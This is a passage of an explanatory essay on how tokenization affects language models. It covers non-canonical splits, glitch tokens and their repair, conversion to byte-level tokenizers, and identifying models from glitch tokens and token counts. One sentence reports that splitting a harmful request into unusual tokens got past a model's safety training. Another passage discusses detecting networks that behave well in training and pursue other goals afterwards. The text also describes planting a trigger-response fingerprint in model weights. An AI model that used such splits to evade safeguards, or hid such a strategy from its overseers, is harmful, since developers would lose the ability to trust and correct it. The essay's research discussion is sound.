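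Chat users rarely notice any of this, because special tokens separate their message from the reply. If someone sends "Hello wor" to a chatbot, the model answers the message instead of continuing the word. The problem remains when a model completes code, when someone uses a base model directly, and when a developer writes the first words of the model's reply.

A persona prompt can't remove the misleading split and could only make the right continuation more probable despite it. In the copying task, neither an explicit request for a copy nor the full text in the prompt was enough to do that, and a persona would need to have a stronger effect than both.

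### The same question in different pieces

Models handle odd splits much better in text they only have to read. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three post-trained models on 20 benchmarks, with the questions split into canonical tokens, into random finer pieces, or into single characters. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

| Model | Random split | Character by character |
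|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These results are impressive because the models had practically never received such sequences in training, but the shares overstate how well the weaker models did. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo 2 fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when its input was split into single characters. It kept 42% of its score, but guessing would give about 25%, so it kept only about 7 of the roughly 52 points by which it had beaten chance.

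Scores generally fell further as the pieces became smaller. The models nevertheless wrote their replies in normal tokens, whatever split they had received.

Zheng and colleagues also designed four tasks on which they expected a different split to help Llama 3.1 8B. For the first three, they split the input into single characters.

| Task | Canonical | Changed split |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
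| Find words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849-207-991-3. Grouping them from the right gives 8-492-079-913, whose tokens stand for billions, millions, thousands and units. This change nearly doubled the model's accuracy at arithmetic without any training. The gain in counting letters was much smaller, which fits the earlier evidence that the tokenizer is only part of that problem.

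### Differences between languages

English is a favorable case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar experiment in 27 languages with six benchmarks. Random splits lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 24% on average, Qwen3 8B's by 11% and Gemma 3 12B's by 10%. Splitting the text into single characters lowered them by 41%, 16% and 21%.

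Losses were larger in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces per word. Most of the gap remained when the researchers used only splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical one, so longer input doesn't explain the losses. They left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters. Ordinary text in those languages is therefore split about as finely as English text in an extreme test.

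The two studies differ on which tasks suffer most. Zheng and colleagues found smaller losses when models wrote short answers than when they chose among options, and suggested that writing normally split words helps a model recover. Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses for short answers, so that explanation is doubtful, at least outside English.

Larger models did handle random splits better. On a set of multilingual reading questions, the loss from random splits shrank from 14.6% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 10.8% in the 14-billion-parameter version. With half-finished words, larger models did no better or did worse. Random splits require the model to understand an unusual sequence, while half-finished words require it to write one, which training has taught it never to do.

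Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to make Qwen3 8B more robust by training it on English questions split into tokens in many different ways. Their figures mostly show a general improvement at the task, though they describe the training as an effective remedy. The best version raised accuracy from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random splits. The relative loss from random splits stayed about the same, at 8.5% before training and 8.6% after.

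### Characters cut in half

Some canonical tokenizations are so unusual that they cause failures too. Many tokenizers work on bytes instead of characters. The letter ट, from the Devanagari script used for Hindi, takes three bytes, and so does the Chinese character 能. Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits "ट能" into one token with the first two bytes of ट and another with its third byte and all of 能. Neither token is valid text without a suitable neighbor. When asked what "ट能" meant, the model gave an answer about a broken character followed by 능, the Korean reading of 能.

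Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, built up to 100 such phrases for each of five models. Each phrase combined scripts that rarely occur together and used only tokens from the better-trained half of the vocabulary, as measured by Land and Bartolo's indicators. A phrase counted as a failure only if the model failed to reproduce it under four different prompts. The failure rates ranged from 33% for Qwen2.5 to 77% for Exaone, a Korean model, compared with 0% to 20% for pairs of complete tokens with similar training.

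In most of the models, the failures come largely from the particular pair of incomplete tokens rather than the strange mixture of scripts. When the researchers gave the models the same phrases split between characters, Llama 3.1's failure rate fell from 48% to 5% and three other models improved as well, although Exaone still failed half the time and Command-R did slightly worse. A well-trained token can still cause failures next to certain other tokens, so a search that tests tokens one at a time would miss these cases.

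One of the four prompts asked for the output of a short Python program, and the others asked the model to repeat, define or discuss the phrase. The failures therefore persisted across several kinds of request, but the researchers did not assign the model different characters.

### What post-training changes

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models become robust to unusual splits during post-training. If they are right, the stage that installs the Assistant persona also changes how the model handles tokenization, so tokenizer effects would not lie entirely beneath the persona.

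Their evidence comes from models saved at successive stages of post-training. They gave each model open-ended instructions character by character, then measured the spelling and grammar of its replies. The base models wrote near-nonsense. At most 32% of their words were among the 10,000 most common in English, and one reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with the first stage of post-training, in which developers train the model on example dialogues.

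But a second test suggests that base models can read these splits. When asked to repeat an oddly split word and correct any typing errors, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 90.8% of cases and the post-trained version in 92.0%. Both versions were then given a misspelled word in normal tokens and a correctly spelled word in an odd split. When asked which was misspelled, they did about as well as guessing, at 48.2% and 55.8%. Both apparently recognize the word but treat the odd split as bad spelling. The base model then continues in the same bad spelling, while the post-trained model gives a fluent reply.

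This evidence suggests that post-training changes a model's output much more than its processing, by teaching it not to imitate the apparent style of the user's text. The reading test covered only single words in one model family, and the instruction to correct errors may have helped, so models may still differ in how well they understand longer passages. Ghosh and Jyothi tested only post-trained models, so their work can't settle the question.

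The Assistant's personality may have little to do with the change. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B normally on example dialogues, 79% of the words in its replies were common English words. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels also worked, but the share was only 7% without any marker between instruction and reply. It was 18% when the researchers cut ordinary replies in two and trained the model to continue the first half as if it were an instruction. The model apparently needs to learn that a reply is a separate turn with its own style, and it might learn that equally well from a character other than the Assistant.

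None of these studies varies the persona, but the explanation offered for the base models suggests a test. A chatbot is told to imitate the user's spelling and then given a correctly spelled message tokenized character by character. Misspellings in its answer would show that a persona can bring back an effect that post-training had hidden. A copy editor persona given the same message should answer normally.

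It is also unclear whether a persona prompt works as well when the prompt itself is split in unusual ways. Ghosh and Jyothi changed how the questions were split but left the system prompt, where developers usually describe the persona, in its normal tokens. They cite a 2025 study by Geh and colleagues in which splitting a harmful request in certain ways, without changing its text, got past a model's safety training, so the Assistant answered a request it would normally refuse.

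## Repairing glitch tokens without changing the network

Experiments by Zheng and colleagues showed that networks handle unusual splits fairly well. A developer could therefore replace a glitch token in the input with other tokens that spell the same text. *GlitchPatch* uses this idea for a repair that changes neither the tokenizer nor any weight. The repair also helps to locate the fault, because a network that fails on a string however the software splits it can't handle the text, while success with a different split means the problem was the original split.

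For example, "fortawesome" is a single glitch token. The model describes an icon library if the prompt contains "fort awesome", with a space, but a game about building forts if the space is missing. The network evidently contains information about the library, and the repair should bring out the library description without adding the space.

### Why deleting merge rules backfires

The simplest repair is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer stops one step earlier. In the toy vocabulary, though, deleting the rule that creates the leftover token "ar" also prevents the tokenizer from building "car" or "art", so "cart" becomes four single letters.

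Qwen3.8-27B has the same problem with "rastructure", a glitch token that the tokenizer needs to build "Infrastructure". The model handles "Infrastructure" normally as one token, but deleting "rastructure" splits the word into three tokens, and the model then fails on it.

The researchers measured the damage with their tests of repeating, spelling and counting characters, and counted any token that failed at least one test as a glitch token. Deleting the last merge of every glitch token fixed 36.8% of them in Llama-3.1-8B but broke 9.7% of the normal tokens. Because there are almost five times as many normal tokens as glitch tokens, the deletion fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300. The share of failing tokens also rose in Qwen3.8-27B. Undoing more merges broke more normal tokens and did not reliably fix more glitch tokens.

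### Finding another path

*GlitchPatch* does not change the merge rules. After the tokenizer encodes the text as usual, a separate program replaces any glitch token with a stored sequence of other tokens that spells the same text. "Infrastructure" remains one token because "rastructure" does not appear in the tokenizer's final sequence.

The stored sequences come from a search. For "fortawesome", the search numbers the positions between the letters from 0, before the "f", to 11, after the last "e". Every normal vocabulary entry that matches part of the string links two positions. If "fort" and "awesome" are normal entries, "fort" links 0 to 4 and "awesome" links 4 to 11. Any chain of links from 0 to 11 is a possible replacement. The search can use pieces from anywhere in the vocabulary, even ones the tokenizer would never use in this string. When the researchers allowed only pieces from a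 token's own merge history, the share of glitch tokens fixed in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.5% to 73.8%.

Some tokens have more than fifty possible replacements, so the program first ranks them by how often their pieces, and neighboring pairs of pieces, fail a few simple tests. It tries the best eight in full prompts and rejects any that fail a basic test of repeating, spelling or counting. Twelve more prompts determine the utility of each remaining candidate:

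U = fixed / 12 − 2 · broken / passed − 0.02 · added / 8

"Passed" is the number of prompts on which the original token already worked, "fixed" and "broken" are the numbers of prompts that the replacement fixes and breaks, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. Suppose a token works on six of the twelve prompts, and a replacement with two tokens fixes five of the others. The replacement's utility is about 0.41. If it also breaks one of the six that worked before, its utility drops to about 0.08. The program takes the candidate with the highest utility, if that exceeds 0.05, and checks it on four new prompts. If the candidate fails any of them, the program keeps the original token.

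When a user now types "fortawesome", the tokenizer still produces the glitch token, the program replaces it with the stored pieces, and the model gives a relevant answer.

### Results in ten models

The researchers applied the method to ten open models from six tokenizer families, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in the Qwen models. The table gives percentages of each model's vocabulary. The middle column, calculated from the paper's counts, includes only tokens the model failed to repeat.

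| Model | Fails any test | Fails to repeat | Fails any test after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.4 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.4 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.9 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12.5 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14.2 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.5 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.2 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
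| DeepSeek-VL2 | 15.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 |

On average, the method fixed 85.10% of the glitch tokens and reduced the glitch rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. The final tests used different prompts from the search, so the replacements were not simply tuned to the test questions. Normal tokens could not get worse, because the program never replaces them.

The repair also helped with tasks more natural than spelling. The researchers sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models, whether or not the method had fixed them. When asked about things with a glitch token in their name, the models gave relevant answers 69.3% of the time, up from 43.7%. They copied sentences exactly 65.7% of the time, up from 39.5%. Across all ten models, the substitution also made the text after a glitch token slightly easier to predict, lowering loss on the next 32 tokens by 3.8%.

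The glitch rates are far higher than Land and Bartolo's, partly because the definition of a glitch, like that of Li and colleagues, includes ordinary spelling and counting mistakes. About a fifth of the glitch tokens failed only the counting test. The researchers argue that these failures depend on the token, since at least 80% of each vocabulary passed that test. But a model that miscounts long words more often than short ones would produce the same pattern.

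An appendix repeats the analysis with narrower definitions.

| A glitch token is one that fails | Glitch tokens in ten models | Mean share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| repeating, spelling or counting | 265,098 | 85.10% |
| repeating or spelling | 207,604 | 83.97% |
| repeating | 146,079 | 82.24% |

The repair works almost as well on tokens that a model can't repeat, so easier spelling and counting explain little of its success. But even the narrowest of the three definitions covers about 8% of an average vocabulary. A token counts after a single failed request, which is a looser standard than Land and Bartolo's. None of the definitions isolates under-trained tokens, so the fix rate for those could be higher or lower.

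In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 glitch tokens (5%) have no replacement. They are short basic units or single bytes that the program can't split further. Another 7.5% had alternatives but still couldn't be repaired, in most cases because none was enough of an improvement. Repair worked for 85.4% of tokens with one to three alternatives and 98.7% of those with more than fifty.

### Repairs inside the network

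Other methods repair the network itself. *GlitchProber* corrects the activity of neurons in intermediate layers while the model runs. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GlitchEdit, which mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of up to ten normal neighbors. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds small branches to the network, amounting to less than 0.1% of its parameters, and a gate that switches them on for certain inputs.

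*GlitchPatch* compared all four on the same ten models.

| Method | What it changes | Mean share fixed | Normal tokens broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activity in intermediate layers | 24.63% | 382 |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.39% | 182 |
| GlitchCleaner | Added branches in the layers | 70.73% | 713 |
| GlitchPatch | The input tokens | 85.10% | 0 |

The damage to normal tokens is tiny in every case, averaging less than 0.05%. The fix rates are less certain. GlitchProber's own paper reports an average of 50.06%, and Fan and colleagues report 86.88% for GlitchCleaner, slightly more than *GlitchPatch* reports for its own method. These figures come from different models and tests. The researchers who ran the comparison also included their own method in it, and several of them helped develop GlitchEdit.

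A repair can succeed without acting where the fault began. GlitchCleaner's branches can compensate in later layers for a poor vector that entered at the first layer. *GlitchPatch* gives better evidence of where the fault began because it leaves every layer unchanged. For the tokens it fixes, those layers could already handle the text and needed only different vectors for it. GlitchEdit instead keeps the token and changes its vector, which fixed more than half of the cases.

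So the fault usually lies in the pairing of a token with its embedding, rather than in the network as a whole or the tokenizer alone. The same network succeeds when the text arrives as other tokens, and the two Llama models share a tokenizer but differ in their number of glitch tokens, with 22,026 in the smaller model and 15,878 in the larger. Because the fault depends on the weights as well as the tokenizer, the stored replacements are specific to one set of weights, and developers have to run the search again after any further training.

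This conclusion applies only to the input tokens that the substitution fixed. It doesn't settle what is wrong with the others. If a model writes a stray spam phrase that was not in the prompt, as OpenAI's Codex did, there is nothing in the prompt to replace. *GlitchPatch* also cites odd text from Claude Opus 5 as a glitch-token problem, but that text may have a different cause.

A persona prompt can't make the substitution, because "fortawesome" still enters the network as the same single token. A careful proofreader persona could ask the user to retype the name with a space, but that would change the text.

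### Replacing the tokenizer

A more drastic repair removes the old vocabulary and retrains the network to read bytes, the 256 basic units of stored text. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted Olmo 3 7B this way, and *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models in the *GlitchPatch* tests.

Bolmo adds a small network at each end of the original network. The first groups bytes into patches, which mostly cover the same stretches of text as the old tokens, and passes one vector per patch to the original layers. The second turns the results back into bytes. The researchers first froze the original layers while the new parts learned to imitate the old tokenizer and embeddings. They then trained everything together on less than 1% of the amount of text normally used for pre-training.

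The Qwen conversion has no patches, so every byte passes through the whole network. The researchers cut the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, which are the 256 bytes plus special and reserved tokens. The old vocabulary already had an embedding for each byte, so they needed no new ones. But they trained all the weights further, so the result is not the original network with a different tokenizer.

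The table shows scores before and after each conversion. Olmo 3 and Bolmo are base models here, while Qwen3.8 is an assistant answering without step-by-step reasoning. The programming tests differ slightly between the two pairs.

| Task | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B | Qwen3.8-27B | Byte version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating characters and words (CUTE) | 56.9 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.1 | 68.0 | 96.4 | 96.0 |
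| Programming, first attempt | 49.0 | 40.6 | 92.7 | 90.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 35.4 | 31.1 | 81.9 | 76.2 |

Most abilities survived, though the losses were larger in Bolmo. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of Bolmo's remaining gap to the extra training rather than to the bytes. Part of Bolmo's gain on CUTE comes from exercises in its training text that were modeled on CUTE. But Olmo 3 still did worse than Bolmo at character tasks after the same amount of training on the same text, a control the Qwen project lacks, so the bytes helped Bolmo too.

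The researchers also transferred instruction-following from one tokenizer to the other. They took a version of Olmo 3 that its developers had post-trained to follow instructions, subtracted the base model's inner-layer weights from that version's, and added the difference to Bolmo. Bolmo's IFEval score rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the post-trained Olmo 3's 66.9%. Following instructions, which is part of what makes an assistant, evidently doesn't depend on the old vocabulary. But IFEval measures only how well a model follows instructions, so these scores are little evidence of whether a persona's character would survive the move.

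### What disappears with the old vocabulary

In the byte version of Qwen, "rastructure" is eleven tokens, so the single badly learned embedding that could make it fail no longer exists. Each text also has exactly one encoding. The bytes of "Hello wor" are always the first nine bytes of "Hello world", so a prompt that stops in the middle of a word no longer distorts the network's predictions of what follows.

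Bolmo's break is less complete because it keeps the old input embeddings. To each byte's own vector, it adds the embedding of the longest old token that ends at that byte. In the toy vocabulary, "art" is a single token, so the original network would never receive the leftover "ar" when reading that word. A network converted like Bolmo would receive the embedding of "ar" at the letter "r". A poor vector could still affect the input, although the extra training might also correct it. Minixhofer and colleagues say that a larger input network could replace the old embeddings without loss of performance. Neither project seems to have tested its original model's glitch tokens after the conversion.

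Counting remained hard without reasoning. Qwen's byte version counted Chinese characters correctly 36.5% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the original model. The original already received most Chinese characters whole, so lack of access to the characters can't explain its low score. With reasoning, the byte version scored 100% and the original 93%. This agrees with the earlier evidence that access to the characters is only part of the problem.

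The model also lost some knowledge in the conversion. Its accuracy at choosing a Chinese character with the same pronunciation as another fell from 96.5% to 57.5%, and reasoning recovered only part of the loss. Early in training, the model could not give the Chinese equivalents of any of twelve English technical terms, though it could answer questions about most of them in English. It later got all twelve right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had kept the concepts but lost the link between them and their written Chinese forms. The losses were greater in languages missing from the new training text. When asked in Hindi for the capital of India, the model answered "Hindi". It wrote acceptable text in only half of the 22 languages tested, though it could still copy a sentence in all of them.

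A byte vocabulary has artifacts of its own. A Chinese character takes three bytes, so the model must predict three bytes correctly in a row. One wrong byte can produce an invalid sequence or a different valid character. In some outputs, a multiplication sign became a geometric shape whose encoding starts with the same byte. The software can block invalid sequences, but it can't detect when a valid symbol is the wrong one.

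Repetition was harder to control. The converted model repeated itself in 46% of its answers by a broad measure, but in only 4% to 6% by a stricter one. The usual remedy, lowering the probability of tokens that have already appeared, does little when there are only 256 bytes and the common ones all appear within a few steps. A style guide in the system prompt didn't help either, because the model didn't follow it. Further training almost eliminated the repetition, but mostly by teaching the model to skip its reasoning.

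## Identifying models by their tokens

A model's response to a glitch token depends on its weights as well as its vocabulary, so the response may show where an undocumented model comes from. In 2023, a researcher used " SolidGoldMagikarp" to match OpenAI's early instruct models, which the company had post-trained to follow instructions, with their base models. A base model has no Assistant character, so if an instruct model shares its odd response, that response must have survived the training that added the character.

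### Instruct models and their base models

The researcher guessed that glitch tokens get their odd meanings by chance. A token's untrained embedding may stay near its random starting value, which may happen to be close to a real word's embedding. The network will then treat the token much like that word. Networks should therefore make related mistakes if they were trained from the same starting values, and unrelated ones otherwise. An instruct model begins as a copy of its base model, so it should make the base model's mistakes.

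With the largest models, the replies alone showed a pattern. Text-davinci-002 replied with "disperse", text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT replied with "distribute", and their shared base model, code-davinci-002, produced both words. Another base model, davinci, behaved differently. The smaller base models' replies varied so much that the researcher could not tell by eye whether they matched anything, even at a lower temperature.

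The researcher therefore compared probabilities. They asked each instruct model to repeat the string and noted a token that it strongly favored at the start of its answer. They then gave five base models the same prompt and looked up that token's probability in each. The table shows the two base models with the highest probabilities.

| Instruct model | Favored token | Its own probability | Highest base model | Second highest |
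|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re" | 24.4% | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" | 65.2% | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" | 11.9% | curie, 2.79% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis" | 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32.0% | davinci, 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist" | 99.8% | code-davinci-002, 32.7% | ada, 0.06% |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc" | 67.2% | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
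| davinci-instruct-beta | "e" | 22.8% | babbage, 0.07% | davinci, 0.06% |

The researcher counted the first five rows as matches and found no match for the last two. The matches for text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are strong, because in each case the matching base model gave the token more than 380 times the probability that any other base model gave it.

The other two matches are much weaker. Ada's probability for "Re" was only about 1.5 times davinci's. Babbage's probability for "An" was 2.5 times the runner-up's, but babbage led by the same factor for text-davinci-001, which the researcher didn't match to any model. One reader pointed out that the evidence for ada was weaker than for this rejected match, and thought the ada match shouldn't count as a solid success.

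The names give the weak matches some support. If the highest of the five probabilities fell at random, ada, babbage and curie would all come first for the instruct models named after them only once in 125 times. But in the last two rows the names are evidence against the method, because davinci came third for text-davinci-001 and second for davinci-instruct-beta. Perhaps these two models came from a base model that the researcher didn't test, or later training changed their responses too much for the method to match them.

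Post-training also changed the response in the strongest cases. Code-davinci-002 gave nearly equal probability to "dis", which begins "disperse", and "dist", which begins "distribute". Text-davinci-002 gave "dis" a probability of 99.99% and "dist" about four in a billion, while text-davinci-003 gave "dist" 99.84% and "dis" 0.15%. The two text-davinci models had inherited the same pair of wrong answers, and post-training made each strongly favor a different one, so someone who compared only these two models might well conclude that they were unrelated.

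The matches don't confirm the guess about starting values. An instruct model inherits all the weights of its base model, including anything the network learned about the token in pre-training, so the matches could appear even if the starting values had no lasting influence. Some GPT-3 embeddings contained learned information, as the replies to " gmaxwell" showed. A better test would train some networks from the same starting values on different text, and others from different starting values on the same text. The published probabilities also cover only one token, with prompts that varied between rows, although the researcher reported similar results for other glitch tokens.

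A colleague suggested the idea behind the experiment, with a more ambitious use in mind. He suspected that networks trained on similar data can settle into different strategies that agree on familiar inputs but differ on strange ones. One possible strategy is to behave well throughout training and pursue other goals afterwards. If a network settles on its strategy early and strange inputs reveal it, developers could detect a dangerous strategy while the network was still too weak to hide it, then restart training from new random values.

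Several readers found this promising but saw problems. Developers would need an example of a deceptive network to know what its fingerprint looks like, and the example would have to be too weak to do harm. One reader noted that the experiment may have picked up meaningless differences in starting values, which could vary between networks with the same goals. Another wanted to know how often the method produces false matches and misses real ones. Measuring this requires tests on models with known ancestry. A match on " SolidGoldMagikarp" is evidence of common ancestry but is not evidence about a network's goals.

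### A response planted on purpose

In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) deliberately planted an odd response like those OpenAI's instruct models inherited by accident, so that developers could recognize copies of their own models. They used Land and Bartolo's indicator to find under-trained tokens. They joined 11 to 15 of these at random to make a trigger and another five to make a response, then trained the model on this single pair for 30 passes. To check a suspect model, the developer sends the trigger and looks for the response, which requires no access to the weights.

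All four models tested, each with about 7 billion parameters, learned the pair. When the tokens were instead drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, two of the four models never learned the response. Llama 2 learned it but also gave it to 92.6% of 500 random strings, so it had apparently learned to answer almost any gibberish that way. With under-trained tokens, Llama 2 gave the response to only 28 of the 500 strings (5.6%), Vicuna to 14, and the other two models to none.

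Cai and colleagues then trained Llama 2 further on four datasets, ranging from school mathematics to multilingual conversations, and the response survived each time. Their reported success rate of 100% means four passes in four attempts, since a model with one trigger either passes or fails. They report that the response also survived further training in two of the other models. Ordinary text rarely contains under-trained tokens, so further training has little direct effect on their embeddings.

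The experiments did not test whether a persona prompt before the trigger would disturb the response. A provider could probably disable the trigger without training, by using a program like the one in *GlitchPatch* to replace glitch tokens before they reach the network. Cai and colleagues admit that publishing the method makes it easier for someone with a stolen model to search for the trigger.

### Quasar Alpha

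Anonymous models are a harder test, because Cai and colleagues knew what they had planted and OpenAI's model names were strong clues to ancestry. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies, sometimes offers a model before its official launch without naming its maker. Users try to identify the model, and the maker usually reveals what it is later.

OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025) announced the first of these, Quasar Alpha, on 3 April. The notice described it only as an early version of a model from an unnamed AI lab, with a context window of a million tokens.

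A Reddit user soon found that Quasar Alpha mishandled 给主人留下些什么吧, which means roughly "leave something for the owner". In o200k, OpenAI's vocabulary since GPT-4o, the whole phrase is a single token, number 177431, and users had already reported the same trouble in GPT-4o. The website of 16x Prompt, a tool for programmers, cited this as evidence that OpenAI had made the model, but said that another lab might use the same tokenizer, or that the fault might lie in the connection between OpenRouter and the program the user had typed the phrase into.

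Other clues came from outside the tokenizer. Quasar Alpha's reply IDs began the same way as OpenAI's. Kilo's *Quasar Alpha* noted that the model accepted an optional "name" field in messages, which only OpenAI and xAI supported at the time. Another theory was that the model came from SILX AI, a small lab that already had models named Quasar. 16x Prompt considered this unlikely because OpenRouter was processing about 10 billion tokens a day for the model, and a small lab would struggle to pay for that much computing.

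On 14 April, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) confirmed that Quasar Alpha was a test version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Willison, a presenter had already mentioned the codename by accident during OpenAI's launch broadcast.

The Chinese phrase thus pointed to the right company, but it could not distinguish GPT-4.1 from other models that use o200k. The finding also came from one user's report.

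### Pony Alpha and the subtraction

The model Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026. The blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* describes a way to test a model's tokenizer without looking for mistakes in its replies. Services like OpenRouter charge by the token, so they report how many tokens each prompt contained. Different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so these counts can help identify which tokenizer a model uses.

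The reported total includes text that the user can't see, such as a system prompt. To remove it, the tester sends a prompt p, sends it again with a string s added, and subtracts:

tokens in s = count(p + s) − count(p)

In the post's invented example, the service reports 2,014 tokens for "Hello" and 2,018 for "Hello elephant", so the added word takes 4 tokens. A tokenizer with a single entry for the word would have given a total of 2,015.

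The subtraction also cancels out the tokens in any persona prompt. If the provider added a 300-token description of a pirate, the two totals would be 2,314 and 2,318, and the difference would still be 4.

However, the added string must not merge with the text before it. In the toy vocabulary from the beginning, "ca" takes two tokens (c-a) and so does "cart" (car-t). A tester who added "rt" to "ca" would calculate that "rt" takes no tokens, although it takes two on its own. Starting the added string with a space usually prevents this.

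The post compares Pony Alpha's token counts for 17 strings with those from four public tokenizers. The table shows five of the strings and the total scores. GLM-4 comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu.

| String | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 中文测试文本示例 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Two special tokens from GLM | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
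| A special token from DeepSeek | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Matches in all 17 strings | – | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Special tokens are especially useful for identifying a model because a tokenizer counts each of its own as one token but splits another developer's into many, like ordinary text. This works only if the service accepts special tokens in a user's message, as it evidently did in this case.

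The totals overstate how close the other tokenizers were, because six of the 17 strings produce the same count in all four tokenizers. Each tokenizer would therefore score at least 6 whichever of them Pony Alpha used. On the remaining eleven strings, GLM-4 matched ten, Qwen2.5 matched five, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 matched four each.

Only the emoji did not match GLM-4. The author suggests that Z.ai had slightly updated its tokenizer, which would fit a new model. The mismatch at least indicates that Pony Alpha's tokenizer was not identical to GLM-4's. From the counts, the author concludes only that the two tokenizers were very similar. To identify the model as GLM-5, the author also relied on reports that Z.ai was about to release a model of that name.

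That guess was correct. Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), confirms that the company had released GLM-5 anonymously as Pony Alpha. In the report's preliminary breakdown of users' guesses, 25% chose Claude Sonnet 5, 20% a DeepSeek model and 10% a version of Grok, while the rest chose GLM-5. More than half were therefore wrong, although anyone could have identified at least the model's family with a few short prompts and a subtraction.

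### Ox Alpha

Z.ai repeated the experiment that summer. Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August 2026, and users began counting its tokens almost immediately. The next day, 凤凰网's *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, described a user's test of ten models with 11 strings. Ox Alpha's token counts matched GLM's on all 11, and no other developer's model matched more than four. In a test with digits, DeepSeek used 98 tokens, while Ox Alpha and GLM both used 29.

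Larger tests had the same result. International Business Times' *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access* reports a match on 30 of 30 strings. It adds that Ox Alpha's raw counts differed from GLM-5.3's only by what seemed to be a standard wrapper around the prompt, which the subtraction would cancel. Tabbit cites a review that reported a match with GLM-5.3 on 50 of 50 strings. These figures are secondhand, and the reviewer had not repeated the measurements. The tests may also have shared some strings, so adding their results together could count those strings twice.

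Errors in Ox Alpha's replies were less helpful than the counts, which favored one developer. 凤凰网 mentions a theory that the model came from Xiaomi, based partly on a tokenizer error that reportedly matched Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5. International Business Times refers to "dirty token" errors that users had previously seen in both Qwen and GLM models. Neither article explains these errors well enough for a reader to check them. If the reports are accurate, the errors were compatible with three developers.

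Other evidence came from outside the tokenizer. Ox Alpha accepted the same restricted set of options as GLM-5.3, which had received them only two days before Ox Alpha appeared. Both models seemed to have a knowledge cutoff of roughly November 2025. Some of Ox Alpha's error messages reportedly matched those from Z.ai's servers byte for byte. That would connect Ox Alpha to those servers, but as Tabbit points out, Z.ai could in principle host a model it had not developed.

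News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) reports that Z.ai identified Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August and published its weights the same day. Users had inferred the right developer and family from the token counts, but they had compared Ox Alpha with GLM-5.3, a considerably different model. According to TechNode, GLM-5.3-Flash was the first model in the GLM-5 series designed from the start to handle images and video as well as text.

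If the two models share a tokenizer, they will match on every string, so testing more strings would not have separated them. A better clue was that Ox Alpha could read images, while the version of GLM-5.3 available at the time accepted only text. This suggested that Ox Alpha was a new member of the GLM family, as some observers had already guessed.

### What Ox Alpha called itself

Either Z.ai or OpenRouter had anticipated that people would try to identify Ox Alpha by asking it what model it was. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM*, published three days before the official confirmation, found that the system prompt told the model to call itself "ox-alpha", to attribute itself to an undisclosed organization, and not to claim to be any other model.

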